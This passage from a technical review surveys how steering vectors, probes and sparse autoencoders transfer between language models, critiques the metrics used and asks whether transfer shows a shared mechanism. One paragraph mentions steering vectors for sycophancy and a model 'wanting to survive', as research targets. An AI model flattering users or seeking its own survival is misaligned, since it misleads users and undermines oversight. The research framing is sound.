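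Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied why steering is unreliable, using 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of a Llama 2 chat model. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the vector clearly separated examples with the behaviour from those without it. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple an approximation for some behaviours. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also finds that separation predicts steering success, across several model families. It therefore makes sense to check this separation in the target model before attributing a weak result to the map.

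The steering ratio hides this variation because it divides one average by another. Suppose the native vector has an effect of +20 on six prompts and −5 on four, for an average of 10, while the carried vector has an effect of +6 on all ten. The ratio is 0.6, even though the carried vector is more reliable. Reporting the share of prompts that each vector moves in the right direction would show this.

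### Language models as judges

Open-ended behaviours often have no word list or margin to measure, so researchers ask a language model to rate the steered text, as in the exclusivity score. These model judges seem to agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, though the evidence is thin. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) cites a check from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, in which five people each rated 30 steered texts. Their ratings correlated at 0.57 with one another and at 0.58 with the judge's. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports 82% agreement between judges and people on whether a steered text shows the intended reasoning strategy more clearly than an unsteered one.

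Raw agreement can overstate how reliable a judge is when one answer is much more common. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), a judge and a separate classifier agreed on 94.9% of responses to harmful requests. But each flagged only about a tenth of the responses, so two unrelated scorers with the same rates would have agreed on 81%. On harmless requests, the judge counted 46% of responses as refusals, while a search for explicit refusal phrases found 34%.

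Judges rank methods more reliably than they score single texts. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), two judges largely agreed on how methods ranked, but verdicts on individual texts changed with the judge and with the wording of its instructions. *MetaSteer* (2026) found that three judges ranked methods alike but differed somewhat in how high they scored. Such differences can affect transfer ratios, which depend on the rating scale. Suppose a judge rates unsteered text 1 out of 5, text steered with the carried vector 2, and text steered with the native vector 3. Dividing the raw ratings gives a ratio of 0.67, but subtracting the unsteered rating from both first gives 0.5.

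A judge can also be consistently wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that judges with repeatable verdicts are often strongly biased by the order of the texts. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* guards against this by showing the steered and unsteered outputs in random order. It also randomly varies which end of the concept the judge must pick, such as the happier or the sadder output, so a judge that always picks the stranger-looking output would be right only half the time.

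## How well do transferred directions work?

Most published tests move directions between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. The results range from complete success to complete failure, even though these transfers should be relatively easy because the two models share a tokenizer and probably much of their training data. Only a few studies have tried transfers between families.

### Probes between two Pythia models

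Chen and colleagues transferred probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M on eight binary text classification datasets from SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs. For each dataset, they trained a probe on the small model's activations, then mapped the large model's activations into the small model's activation space and applied the probe unchanged. Averaged over the datasets, the transferred probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the large model itself, and they required no labeled activations from the large model.

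Probes that read only a few SAE latents were less reliable. Chen and colleagues picked between 1 and 50 latents whose average activation differed most between the classes, trained a probe on them in the small model, and read the same latents in the large model through the transferred SAE. The unchanged probe worked reasonably well on most datasets but poorly on those about code and language. When they retrained it on the large model's activations, using the same latents, it did almost as well as a probe on the large model's own SAE. The GPT-2 models gave similar results. The transferred latents probably still activate on the right texts but at different strengths, so the old weights and threshold no longer fit.

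### Language vectors between two Gemma models

Chen and colleagues tested steering vectors for 20 languages, transferring them in both directions between Gemma-2-2B (layer 20) and Gemma-2-9B (layer 33). Both layers are about three quarters of the way through their models. They steered the models on 163 prompts, none of which asked for a particular language, and used a language detector to check the answers. Without steering, at most 1% of the answers were in the target language. The table groups the languages by how well their vectors transferred and gives the share of answers in the target language.

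| Languages | 2B, native | 2B, carried from 9B | 9B, native | 9B, carried from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Portuguese | 67–83% | 60–79% | 7–85% | 53–83% |
| Swedish, Greek, Danish, Polish | 42–85% | 18–48% | 1–87% | 1–31% |
| Ten others, such as Czech, Finnish and Hungarian | 19–72% | 0–9% | 0–55% | 0–1% |

In the smaller model, the native vectors worked on 54% of prompts on average and the transferred ones on 29%. Vectors for the six languages in the first row transferred almost completely, while those for the ten in the last row hardly transferred at all. The smaller model has usable native vectors for all ten, so the failure must come from the map. This fits the explanation that the map was fitted on mostly English web pages, with too little text in the rarer languages.

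In the larger model, the native French vector worked on only 9% of prompts, while the one carried from the smaller model worked on 69%. Italian, Dutch and Portuguese show the same pattern. It would be surprising if a small model's French vector were so much better than the large model's own. The ten native vectors that worked on at most 17% of prompts belong to the ten languages from Finnish (fi) to Romanian (ro) in alphabetical order of two-letter code. This looks more like a fault in one part of the experiment than a fact about these languages. For the other ten languages, the native vectors worked on 58% of prompts on average and the carried ones on 20%.

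Chen and colleagues score each language by dividing the transferred vector's success rate by the native vector's and capping the result at 1. Polish and Romanian get the maximum score in the larger model, even though the transferred vectors worked on only about 1% of prompts. The native vectors did no better in these languages, so their scores don't show how well the map works. The language detector also checks only the language of an answer, not whether it makes sense.

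Vectors for following formatting instructions did worse, perhaps because of the missing chat markers and the small number of examples mentioned earlier. Some transferred vectors matched their native counterparts, and others did better than no steering, but none beat the native ones. Transfers from the small model to the large one were generally weak.

### Starting an SAE from a smaller model's

A transferred SAE is a poor substitute for one trained on the target model. The table compares each SAE on its original small model with the transferred version on the larger model, before further training. The loss increase is how much worse the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation.

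| | Pythia 70M to 160M | GPT-2 small to medium | Gemma-2 2B to 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance unexplained, original | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Variance unexplained, carried | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Loss increase, original | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Loss increase, carried | 2.16 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

The carried SAE is a good starting point for training, though. Chen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-160M from random weights and from the carried SAE, and counted the arithmetic operations each needed to reach a given level of variance explained. For levels around 90%, starting from the carried SAE took 30% to 50% fewer operations, including those used to fit the maps. Its decoder directions also rotated less during training than randomly initialized ones, so many of them started close to their final directions. Results on GPT-2 were similar.

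These savings depend on already having the small model's SAE. Chen and colleagues estimate that a full training run for an SAE with 32,768 latents takes $8.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations on the small Pythia model and $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ on the larger one. Half of the larger run is about $6 \times 10^{16}$ operations, which is less than training the small SAE takes. The method saves compute for a group that wants SAEs for both models anyway or can download the small one, but not for someone who trains the small SAE only as a starting point. The estimates exclude the compute needed to run the models and collect activations.

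For small dictionaries, fitting the maps can take more computation than it saves. The head start also shrinks with longer training. Chen and colleagues fitted a power law $L \approx A\,C^{-\beta}$ to the error $L$ after $C$ operations. For Pythia, $\beta$ was 0.16 from a random start and 0.14 from the transferred SAE, and for GPT-2 it was 0.15 and 0.10. The smaller $\beta$ means the transferred SAE's error falls more slowly, so the gap between the two narrows. The fits are rough because they ignore the error that no amount of training removes.

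### Structural and semantic features

To find out which latents transfer well, Chen and colleagues sorted them into structural and semantic ones. They had a language model rewrite sentences from a large text collection five times each, keeping the structure but changing the content. For example, "She packed a tent, a stove, and a map" might become "He sold a cow, a plough, and a barn". A latent for commas in a list is active on both sentences, while a latent for camping is active only on the first. They classified a latent as structural if it was active on every version of a sentence, and as semantic otherwise.

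They then measured how well each latent kept its role. At each token, they multiplied the latent's activation by the amount its decoder vector directly adds to the score of the actual next token. The transfer score is the correlation, across many tokens, between this product for the original latent in the small model and for the transferred latent in the large one. It is high if the two latents are active in the same places and promote the same words.

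Between GPT-2 small and medium, structural latents transferred more consistently than semantic ones. Semantic latents were over-represented both among those that transferred very well and among those that barely transferred. Frequency may explain part of this. A latent that is active on most sentences will tend to be active on all versions of a sentence, so the sorting method probably puts many of the most common latents in the structural group. And common latents vary more in the text used to fit the map, as common languages do. The semantic group is also diverse, since it contains every latent that failed the test for structure.

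A few latents with known functions kept them after transfer. Two latents in GPT-2 small change how confident the model is without favouring particular words, and both kept the properties that identify this kind of latent. Another switches an attention head off by making it attend more to the marker at the start of a text. In GPT-2 medium, the transferred latent still did this for one head, but Chen and colleagues also found that it had the opposite effect, which they could not explain.

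### Steering larger models with vectors from smaller ones

Lee and colleagues used maps fitted on unembedding vectors to transfer steering vectors from the Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the one with 8 billion. These vectors represented behaviours such as sycophancy, hallucination and wanting to survive. Each test question offered two answers, one of which showed the behaviour, and they measured the probability of that answer at a range of steering strengths. They also subtracted toxicity vectors from the GPT-2 models on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. In most cases, the transferred vectors had similar effects to the native ones.

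These results appear as plots without a summary number, and the only comparisons are with native vectors and unsteered models. A random vector of the same length would have been a useful control, especially for toxicity, because a vector that merely garbles the text could also lower its toxicity score.

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* uses similar multiple-choice tasks to compare steering Gemma-2-9B with its own vectors to steering it with vectors transferred from Gemma-2-2B. For each question, it takes the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. On most tasks, these differences are highly correlated across questions between the two kinds of steering.

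The correlation is a weak test because the questions differ a lot even without steering. For example, if the unsteered differences on four questions are 4, 2, −1 and −5, a native vector that adds 1 to each gives 5, 3, 0 and −4. A transferred vector that has no effect leaves the differences unchanged, and the correlation between the two sets is still 1. The paper also reports small squared errors between the two sets, which would be more convincing if it also gave the error for a vector that has no effect.

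In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) carried one direction across a much wider range of sizes, from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-235B-A22B. Reasoning models often interrupt a solution to check it, and this direction makes them do so less, which shortens their answers. Vitenko built it with a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. Vitenko took descriptions from 35 points in a single solution where the model was about to write a phrase such as "Wait", edited each to predict a normal next step, rebuilt the activations from the original and edited descriptions, and averaged the differences.

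Vitenko then used ridge regression to map the direction into three larger Qwen3 models, at a layer about 70% of the way through each. He tuned the steering strength separately for each model and added the vector at paragraph breaks. The table shows the results on 400 questions from MATH, a set of competition-style maths problems, and on 128 harder problems from actual competitions, with accuracy changes in percentage points.

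| Model | Tokens saved, carried direction | Tokens saved, random direction | Tokens saved, native mean difference | Accuracy change, MATH | Accuracy change, competitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B (source) | 30.2% | – | – | −2.1 | −7.0 |
| 8B | 31.9% | −6.6% | 26.7% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| 30B | 30.2% | −7.2% | 25.9% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| 235B | 35.1% | −3.5% | – | −0.8 | −5.6 |

Random directions from the small model, carried through the same maps, made the answers longer, so the savings don't come just from pushing the model or from the map. (For the 235B model, Vitenko ran this control on a separate set of development questions.) The carried direction also beat a mean difference computed from the larger model's own activations, by subtracting the average before "Wait" from the average before ordinary paragraphs. But these are different kinds of direction, and the carried one has no native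 version because Vitenko trained the autoencoder only on the 1.7B model. A like-for-like comparison is possible with the 1.7B model's mean difference. Carried into the 8B model, it saved 22.0% of tokens, about 82% of what the 8B model's own mean difference saved.

The small accuracy losses on MATH are not very informative, since the larger models answer 98% to 99% of these questions correctly without steering. On the competition problems, steering lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 points at every model size. The source model lost the most, so the harm seems to come from suppressing useful checks rather than from the transfer.

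Vitenko also tried to reuse the whole autoencoder by mapping a larger model's activation down to the 1.7B model, describing it in words, rebuilding it from the description and mapping the result back up. This explained 0.334 of the variance for the 8B model and 0.386 for the 30B model, compared with 0.632 for the 1.7B model's own activations. Mapping down and back up without the description explained 0.584 and 0.686, so much of the loss comes from the description step. The descriptions also contained little that was specific to the larger model. At paragraph breaks where one of the two models was more likely to start a check, differences between the descriptions of their activations only weakly predicted the difference in likelihood, with rank correlations between 0.07 and 0.19.

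### Word vectors between families

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* covers the most pairs of families. It tests 56 ordered pairs drawn from 17 base models in the Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families. The two models in each pair are similar in size and come from different families. The score, described earlier, is the correlation between the side effects that a carried word vector and the native one have on other words.

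| Map | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation fitted on the layer's word vectors | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Ridge regression on the same vectors | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Linear map fitted on unembedding vectors | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The maps in the third row are fitted on unembedding vectors, like those of Lee and colleagues, and they do worse, especially early in the model. About 20% to 33% of the way through, they scored only 0.44 to 0.48, while the rotation scored 0.85 to 0.86. Fitting maps without activations saves effort but seems risky for early layers, at least between model families.

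The paper reports that the rotation recovers 92% of the steering capability of a linear map. This figure is the rotation's late-layer score divided by that of ridge regression. The scores are correlations, which ignore the size of the effects, so the figure does not mean that carried vectors are 92% as strong as native ones. A carried vector with a tenth of the native vector's effect on every word would still score 1.

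In the same paper's experiments on image classifiers, a rotated word vector from a language model raised the score of the matching image class by 3.1 units on average. This is 84% of the increase from the best linear map but only 23% of the increase from the classifier's own vector. The paper doesn't compare strength this way between language models in its main results, so those results show that transferred vectors have a similar pattern of effects, not that the effects are equally strong.

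### Truthfulness and sentiment between families

Sadeghi and Becker measured the strength of transferred directions in the chat versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The table shows their probe and steering ratios, where 1 means the transferred direction did as well as the target model's own.

| Source and target | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
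|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA to Qwen | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| LLaMA to Gemma | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Qwen to LLaMA | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma to LLaMA | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The transferred probes kept between 81% and 91% in all twelve cases. The transferred steering vectors kept between 44% and 93%, which was less than the probe kept in eleven of the twelve cases. But by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker fixed in advance, nine cases are inconclusive because the steering ratio falls between 0.5 and 0.8. One of the others counts as sharing only the probe (truthfulness from LLaMA to Gemma), and two count as sharing both the probe and the steering vector (sentiment from either other model into Qwen). Sadeghi and Becker therefore call the result a tendency, not a classification.

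Part of the difference between probing and steering comes from the compressed scale of the probe ratios. The transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of the separation between the two classes, and by this measure the probe ratio exceeded the steering ratio in nine of the twelve cases instead of eleven. Those nine include all six truthfulness cases but only three of the six sentiment cases, so it is doubtful that steering transfers worse than probing for sentiment. The twelve cases are also far from independent, because they involve only three models and two concepts.

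The gap was clearer for a third concept, whether a model can answer a question. Sadeghi and Becker asked the models 4,000 factual questions and looked for a direction that separates the questions a model can answer from those it cannot. Carried probes kept 89% to 96% of the native performance, or 82% to 92% when measured by the distance between classes, even though the models agreed only moderately on which questions they could not answer.

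Steering along the same concept makes a model say "I don't know" more often. On questions where the model was wrong and unsure, transferred vectors had 30% to 79% of the effect of the model's own vector. Random directions had 6% to 30%, so the weakest transferred vectors may have had little effect specific to the concept.

How much of the steering effect survives also depends on which direction is transferred. The vectors in the table are differences between class means. Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions that lie between the mean difference and the best probe. For sentiment, one of these intermediate directions had 0.79 to 1.20 times the effect of the target's own mean difference, and it beat the transferred mean difference in all six cases. This doesn't mean that it transferred better, because the same kind of direction also steers sentiment more strongly within each model.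 The transferred version kept 63% to 85% of the effect of the target's own version. For truthfulness, the intermediate direction beat the transferred mean difference in only two of six cases.

Directions for broader traits can also transfer between model families. For example, Jiralerspong and Bricken successfully translated a sycophancy vector from Llama to Qwen. But many of the latents they transferred between the same two models with a linear map had no recognizable effect in the target model.

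### What predicts success

Whether two models belong to the same family seems to matter less than one might expect, although none of these studies ran the same test within and between families. The Gemma-2 models are close relatives, yet the map between them failed completely for half of the languages. Sadeghi and Becker transferred vectors between models from different companies, and these kept at least 44% of their effect for truthfulness and sentiment, and at least 30% for saying "I don't know". However, the two studies used very different measures. Answering in Greek is all or nothing, whereas a transferred vector can shift the margin between two answers half as much as the native vector does without changing any answer. A vector that kept half of its strength might therefore look like a total failure on the language test and a partial success on the margin test.

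The particular target model may matter as much as its family. Transferred steering vectors for truthfulness worked worst in Gemma-3 and best in Qwen. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* also finds that the arrangement of words in Gemma-3 matches those in other families slightly less well, and Lee and colleagues found weak matches among the Gemma-2 models. But vectors from Gemma transferred to other models about as well as vectors from elsewhere, so Gemma's directions are not the problem.

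How well a direction transfers depends heavily on the concept. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, sentiment vectors kept about 75% of their effect on average, compared with 58% for truthfulness vectors. Their maps also explained more of the variance on the sentiment texts (0.23 to 0.47) than on the truthfulness texts (0.13 to 0.26), which suggests that the maps learned more about sentiment from the neutral text. Given the results for languages and structural latents as well, a direction probably transfers better if the text used to fit the map varies a lot along it.

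The variance explained on the concept's own texts does not predict how well directions transfer between a given pair of models. For truthfulness, the maps into Gemma explained the most variance (0.25 and 0.26), but the steering vectors carried into Gemma had the weakest effects. Heo and colleagues also found no connection between fit and behaviour.

Sadeghi and Becker's native probes did almost equally well at every depth from about three eighths of the way through the model upwards, but steering depends much more on the layer. In Gemma, the native truthfulness vector changed the margin between true and false answers by 0.59 at layer 21 of 48 but by only 0.04 at layer 27. In LLaMA, the effect fell from 0.41 at layer 10 to 0.07 at layer 20. The sentiment vector, by contrast, keeps gaining strength in Qwen's upper layers and stays level in LLaMA's. So the best layer for a transfer depends on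 the concept, and a poor choice of target layer can by itself make a transferred vector useless. Vitenko found that the layer mattered less in the 8B model, where layers 22 to 30 worked about equally well and layer 18 was too weak. None of these experiments tested transferred vectors across every combination of source and target layers.

Reading a concept seems to transfer more reliably than steering it. A transferred probe only needs the target's activations to contain the relevant information where the map can find it, while a transferred steering vector must point mostly in a direction that the target's later layers respond to. Sadeghi and Becker caution that part of the steering loss may come from their maps and not from the models. Chen and colleagues' results can't settle the question, because they tested probes on Pythia and GPT-2 but steering on Gemma.

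This advantage applies to reading a single concept, not everything in an activation. In Vitenko's experiments, the steering direction worked in the larger models as well as in its own, while the mapped autoencoder lost 40% to 50% of the variance it explained in the small model. Steering required the map to preserve only one direction, but a full description of the activation requires it to preserve nearly all of them.

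## Does successful transfer show that two models share a mechanism?

A successful transfer does not by itself show that two models share a mechanism. A transfer experiment connects one layer of model A to one layer of model B, but a mechanism also includes the earlier layers that compute a concept and the later layers that use it.

### The case for a shared mechanism

The argument for a shared mechanism is strongest when the map was fitted on data unrelated to the concept. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on unlabelled Wikipedia text, yet probes for truthfulness and sentiment transferred with little loss, and steering vectors kept a good part of their effect. This is very unlikely to happen by accident. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so a map that sent truthfulness to an arbitrary direction would produce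 a useless probe. A single matrix could hardly map several concepts correctly if model B organised them quite differently from model A.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* goes further, because a single rotation transfers hundreds of words that were left out of the fit, even into models that process images. The paper took the difference between the vectors for "elephant" and "dog" in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, rotated it into Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model, and added it to the activations for one half of an image showing two dogs. Across four source models and 24 pairs of objects, Qwen3-VL reported the new object in only that half in 92% of tests. The rate was 100% with Qwen3-VL's own vector, 90% with a real photo of the new object, and 0% with a rotation fitted on shuffled pairs.

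Some of this effect depends little on what the image shows. When the image was plain grey, steering still made the model name the new object 26% of the time. Qwen3-VL was also trained on images paired with text, which could have aligned its concepts with those of language models. But the paper reports a weaker version of the effect with image classifiers trained without text. Vectors carried in either direction between a classifier and a language model raised the right class or word in all 437 pairs.

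These results suggest that the models arrange concepts in similar ways and that their later layers respond similarly to that arrangement. The models could still compute the concepts differently, as an example with two very small networks shows.

### Two networks with the same answers and different steps

Suppose a network receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and has to output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Two hidden units are enough, and there is more than one way to use them:

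$$\text{Network 1: } y = \text{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$
$$\text{Network 2: } y = \text{ReLU}(a-b) + \text{ReLU}(b-a)$$

Network 1 counts the ones and subtracts 2 if there are two of them. Network 2 checks whether $a$ is larger than $b$ and whether $b$ is larger than $a$.

| Input $(a,b)$ | Network 1, hidden units | Network 1, answer | Network 2, hidden units | Network 2, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
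| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Both networks write the answer into a residual stream that already holds the inputs, so after this layer both streams are $(a, b, y)$. The map between them is the identity, or a rotation if one network uses different axes, with no error on any input. The vector $(0,0,1)$ works as a probe for the answer and as a steering vector that changes it, and both uses transfer perfectly. Training a crosscoder on the two streams would not favor latents specific to one network.

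Now set the second hidden unit of each network to zero.

| Input | Correct answer | Network 1 without its second unit | Network 2 without its second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | **2** | 0 |

Deleting the second unit makes network 1 fail on (1,1) and network 2 fail on (0,1). Deleting the first unit makes network 1 fail on three inputs and network 2 fail on (1,0). No single deletion in network 2 has the same effect as either deletion in network 1, so renumbering the units would not make the networks match.

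A map fitted on the hidden units would have revealed the difference. Both of network 2's hidden units are 0 on the inputs (0,0) and (1,1), but network 1's second unit distinguishes these inputs, so no function of network 2's hidden units can predict network 1's. The streams match only because they contain the inputs and the final answer.

The difference also affects behaviour. If both inputs are 0.5, network 1 outputs 1 and network 2 outputs 0. Steering before the layer can make the outputs differ too. Adding 1 to $a$ when the input is (1,0) changes the output to 0 in network 1 and to 2 in network 2, although the same addition gives identical outputs whenever $a$ starts at 0. Two models could likewise agree on ordinary text but differ on unusual text or under strong steering.

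The example shows that the inference can fail, but not how often it does in language models. Similar architectures, training methods and data may well lead two models to use the same steps, but that argument doesn't depend on transfer, and a successful transfer adds little to it.

### The target's own later layers do the steering

When someone adds a carried vector to B's activations, only B's later layers process it. A steering ratio therefore compares the effects of two vectors inside B, and a high ratio means that the carried vector affects B much as B's native vector does. The ratio doesn't compare how A and B use the concept.

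*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* compares the side effects on other words when B receives either the carried vector for a word or its own. These side effects correlate at 0.72 to 0.78. When each model receives its own vector for the same word, the side effects in the two models agree less well, at 0.44 to 0.45 (0.62 to 0.68 for vectors built from average activations). Part of the higher correlation within B presumably comes from passing both vectors through the same later layers.

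The paper's vectors contain information about the later layers, since each one is the direction that most increases a word's final score. But they summarise those layers as a single matrix, averaged over many texts. Two models can have the same matrix even if their later layers perform different steps, just as multiplying by 2 and then by 3 gives the same result as multiplying by 6.

Two models can also represent things similarly but use those representations differently. The paper found this when comparing language models with DINOv2 and DINOv3, vision models that learn from images without labels. The vision models' activations arrange objects somewhat as language models' activations do, but the directions that influence their outputs don't. When those directions were compared, the vision models were less similar to language models (0.140) than versions with random layers were (0.174).

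### How much of the match comes from the map?

A linear map between two models of width 4,096 has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. It can usually fit 4,096 or fewer pairs of activations exactly, even if the two models have nothing in common. With one activation per text, the 12,800 texts that Sadeghi and Becker used would provide about 52 million numbers to predict, or roughly three per weight. That is enough data to learn a real relationship between the activations, but the fit can't be trusted without testing it on other text.

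A flexible map can also make A appear to share a feature with B when A never uses the information. Suppose A's activations weakly encode the presence of accents, but A's later layers ignore this signal. An unrestricted matrix can amplify the signal until it matches a strong feature in B. A rotation can't, because it preserves lengths. It also has only half as many free parameters, about 8.4 million. In several experiments, a rotation did nearly as well as the best linear map, which is good evidence that those transfers didn't depend mainly on the map's flexibility.

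Researchers on image models have debated this problem for longer, in work on stitching, a technique Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015. According to *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak argued in 2021 that two networks with very different internal representations could not be stitched together, so a successful stitch would be evidence of similar representations. Bansal and colleagues also proposed that all successful networks learn roughly the same representations, which they called the Anna Karenina hypothesis after Tolstoy's line about happy families.

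In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) questioned whether successful transfer shows a shared mechanism. They stitched late layers of small image classifiers into much earlier layers of others and still got high accuracy, although those layers should be doing different work. They suspected that the map had produced activations that differed from the second network's usual ones but happened to lead to the same answers.

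Smith and colleagues then tried to stitch networks known to be different. They trained image classifiers on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds, arranged so that one network could learn only from the digit's shape and another only from the colour. Stitching the colour network into the shape network worked at every layer they tried. Next, they trained a network on plain coloured squares, with no digits, and stitched it into a network trained on grey digits. The combination classified the colours perfectly. They then replaced the first network with thousands of fake activations, made by adding noise to ten random vectors, one per class, and successfully stitched those into the digit classifier. They did the same with clusters of noise and a standard ImageNet classifier. At four of the six positions, accuracy was between 97% and 100%, compared with 76% for the classifier on its own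 images.

These stitches don't show that the two sides represent the same thing. Smith and colleagues trained each stitch on the correct answers, so it only had to send each cluster of activations to a place that the second network associated with the right class. They could even stitch a digit classifier to itself so that it labelled every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. Accuracy fell when they added more noise to the random vectors, which made the clusters overlap.

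Researchers mostly fit maps between language models to predict activations, not answers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) compares both ways of fitting a map, using ten ResNet-18 image classifiers and ten small vision transformers. It tests whether each layer stitches best to itself within one network, and to the corresponding layer in another network with the same architecture.

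| How often the right layer came out as the best match | Map trained on answers | Map fitted on activations |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, ResNet | 64% | 100% |
| Same network, transformer | 24% | 100% |
| Two networks, ResNet | 35% | 66% |
| Two networks, transformer | 10% | 12% |

A similarity measure is hard to trust if it often rates a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. Balogh and Jelasity's explanation, which Hernandez and colleagues also suspected, is that training a map to give correct answers produces activations unlike any the second network normally receives, but which it still classifies correctly. Maps fitted on activations avoid this problem.

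Both kinds of map do badly in the last row. The transformer has twelve blocks, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time. Other similarity measures didn't do much better, and the best reached 35%. So the layer that stitches best may be at a different stage of processing, and a good fit between layer 6 of one language model and layer 10 of another is weak evidence that both have carried out the same processing by those layers.

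A map fitted on activations can also confuse colour with shape. If every red image in the fitting data shows a 0, a map that sends A's direction for red to B's direction for the shape of a 0 will make accurate predictions. Ordinary French text contains both short words like "le" and accented letters, so a map can just as easily connect a feature that A computes from the words to one that B computes from the accents.

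### Why the map should be linear

The problem is much worse with a nonlinear map, because the map can do the computation itself. Suppose network 3 stores $a$ and $b$ but never computes $y$, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, so its stream is $(a, b, 0)$. A nonlinear map with two hidden units can compute $y$ from $a$ and $b$ and send the stream to $(a, b, y)$, which matches network 1 perfectly. A linear map with an offset cannot do this, because $y$ is uncorrelated with $a$ and with $b$ over the four inputs, so the best such map predicts 0.5 for $y$ every time.

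Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this point in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They studied causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Researchers look for a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, replace a variable's value with its value on another input, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper shows that an unrestricted map can align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves the task, assuming, among other things, that every layer keeps full information about the input.

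The theorem doesn't guarantee that the map can be found from limited data, so the researchers tested this on a task of completing sentences like "Anna and Ben found a mango. Ben gave it to", where the right answer is "Anna". With nonlinear maps, the algorithm matched Pythia models of several sizes perfectly, even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task. With linear maps, the match in the 410-million-parameter model improved roughly as the model learned the task, and became nearly perfect only by the end of training.

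This seems a good reason to prefer the simplest map that works. Methods with a nonlinear step, such as MATCHA, may well predict activations better, but their success is weaker evidence that the two models are similar. Successful transfer with a linear map doesn't guarantee a shared mechanism either, because the map can still add features together. It could construct B's "number of ones", $a+b$, from a model that only stores $a$ and $b$ separately.

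### Similar geometry from similar text

Most language models train on much the same web pages and books. That alone might give them similar geometry, because predicting the same text requires recording which words appear in which contexts. GloVe is a table of word vectors computed from counts of how often words appear near each other, and it has no layers. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* rotated GloVe vectors into Qwen3-VL, and they made the model name the intended new object 51% of the time, compared with 74% for language-model vectors limited to the same number of dimensions. In SDXL, an image generator, GloVe vectors changed the object in 43% of pictures and language-model vectors in 55%, while controls stayed at or below 0.2%. GloVe and an image generator can hardly share a mechanism for recognizing objects, so a large part of successful steering doesn't require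 one.

Language models are more similar than word counts and GloVe vectors can explain. Their score for how similarly they arrange words fell only from 0.78 to 0.72 after the paper removed the part those two could explain. The remaining similarity could come from shared computation or from subtler patterns in the text.

Many papers interpret such similarities through the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024. It holds that as neural networks become larger and learn from more data, their representations converge toward a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from text and others from images. The name refers to Plato's ideal forms, to which the hypothesis likens this shared model.

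Huh and colleagues' main evidence was a mutual nearest neighbours score, which is the share of an item's $k$ nearest neighbours that two models have in common, averaged over all items. If three of a photo's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, the score for that photo is 0.3. Using $k=10$ on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, they found that stronger language models scored higher when compared with a vision model.

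Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that this test was too coarse. In a collection of only 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may just be the other vehicles in it. In a larger collection, the vision model might pick out cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks out captions about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The score between images and text stayed stable if the number of neighbours grew with the collection to cover the nearest 1%. The two kinds of model therefore agree on broad categories but not on finer distinctions.

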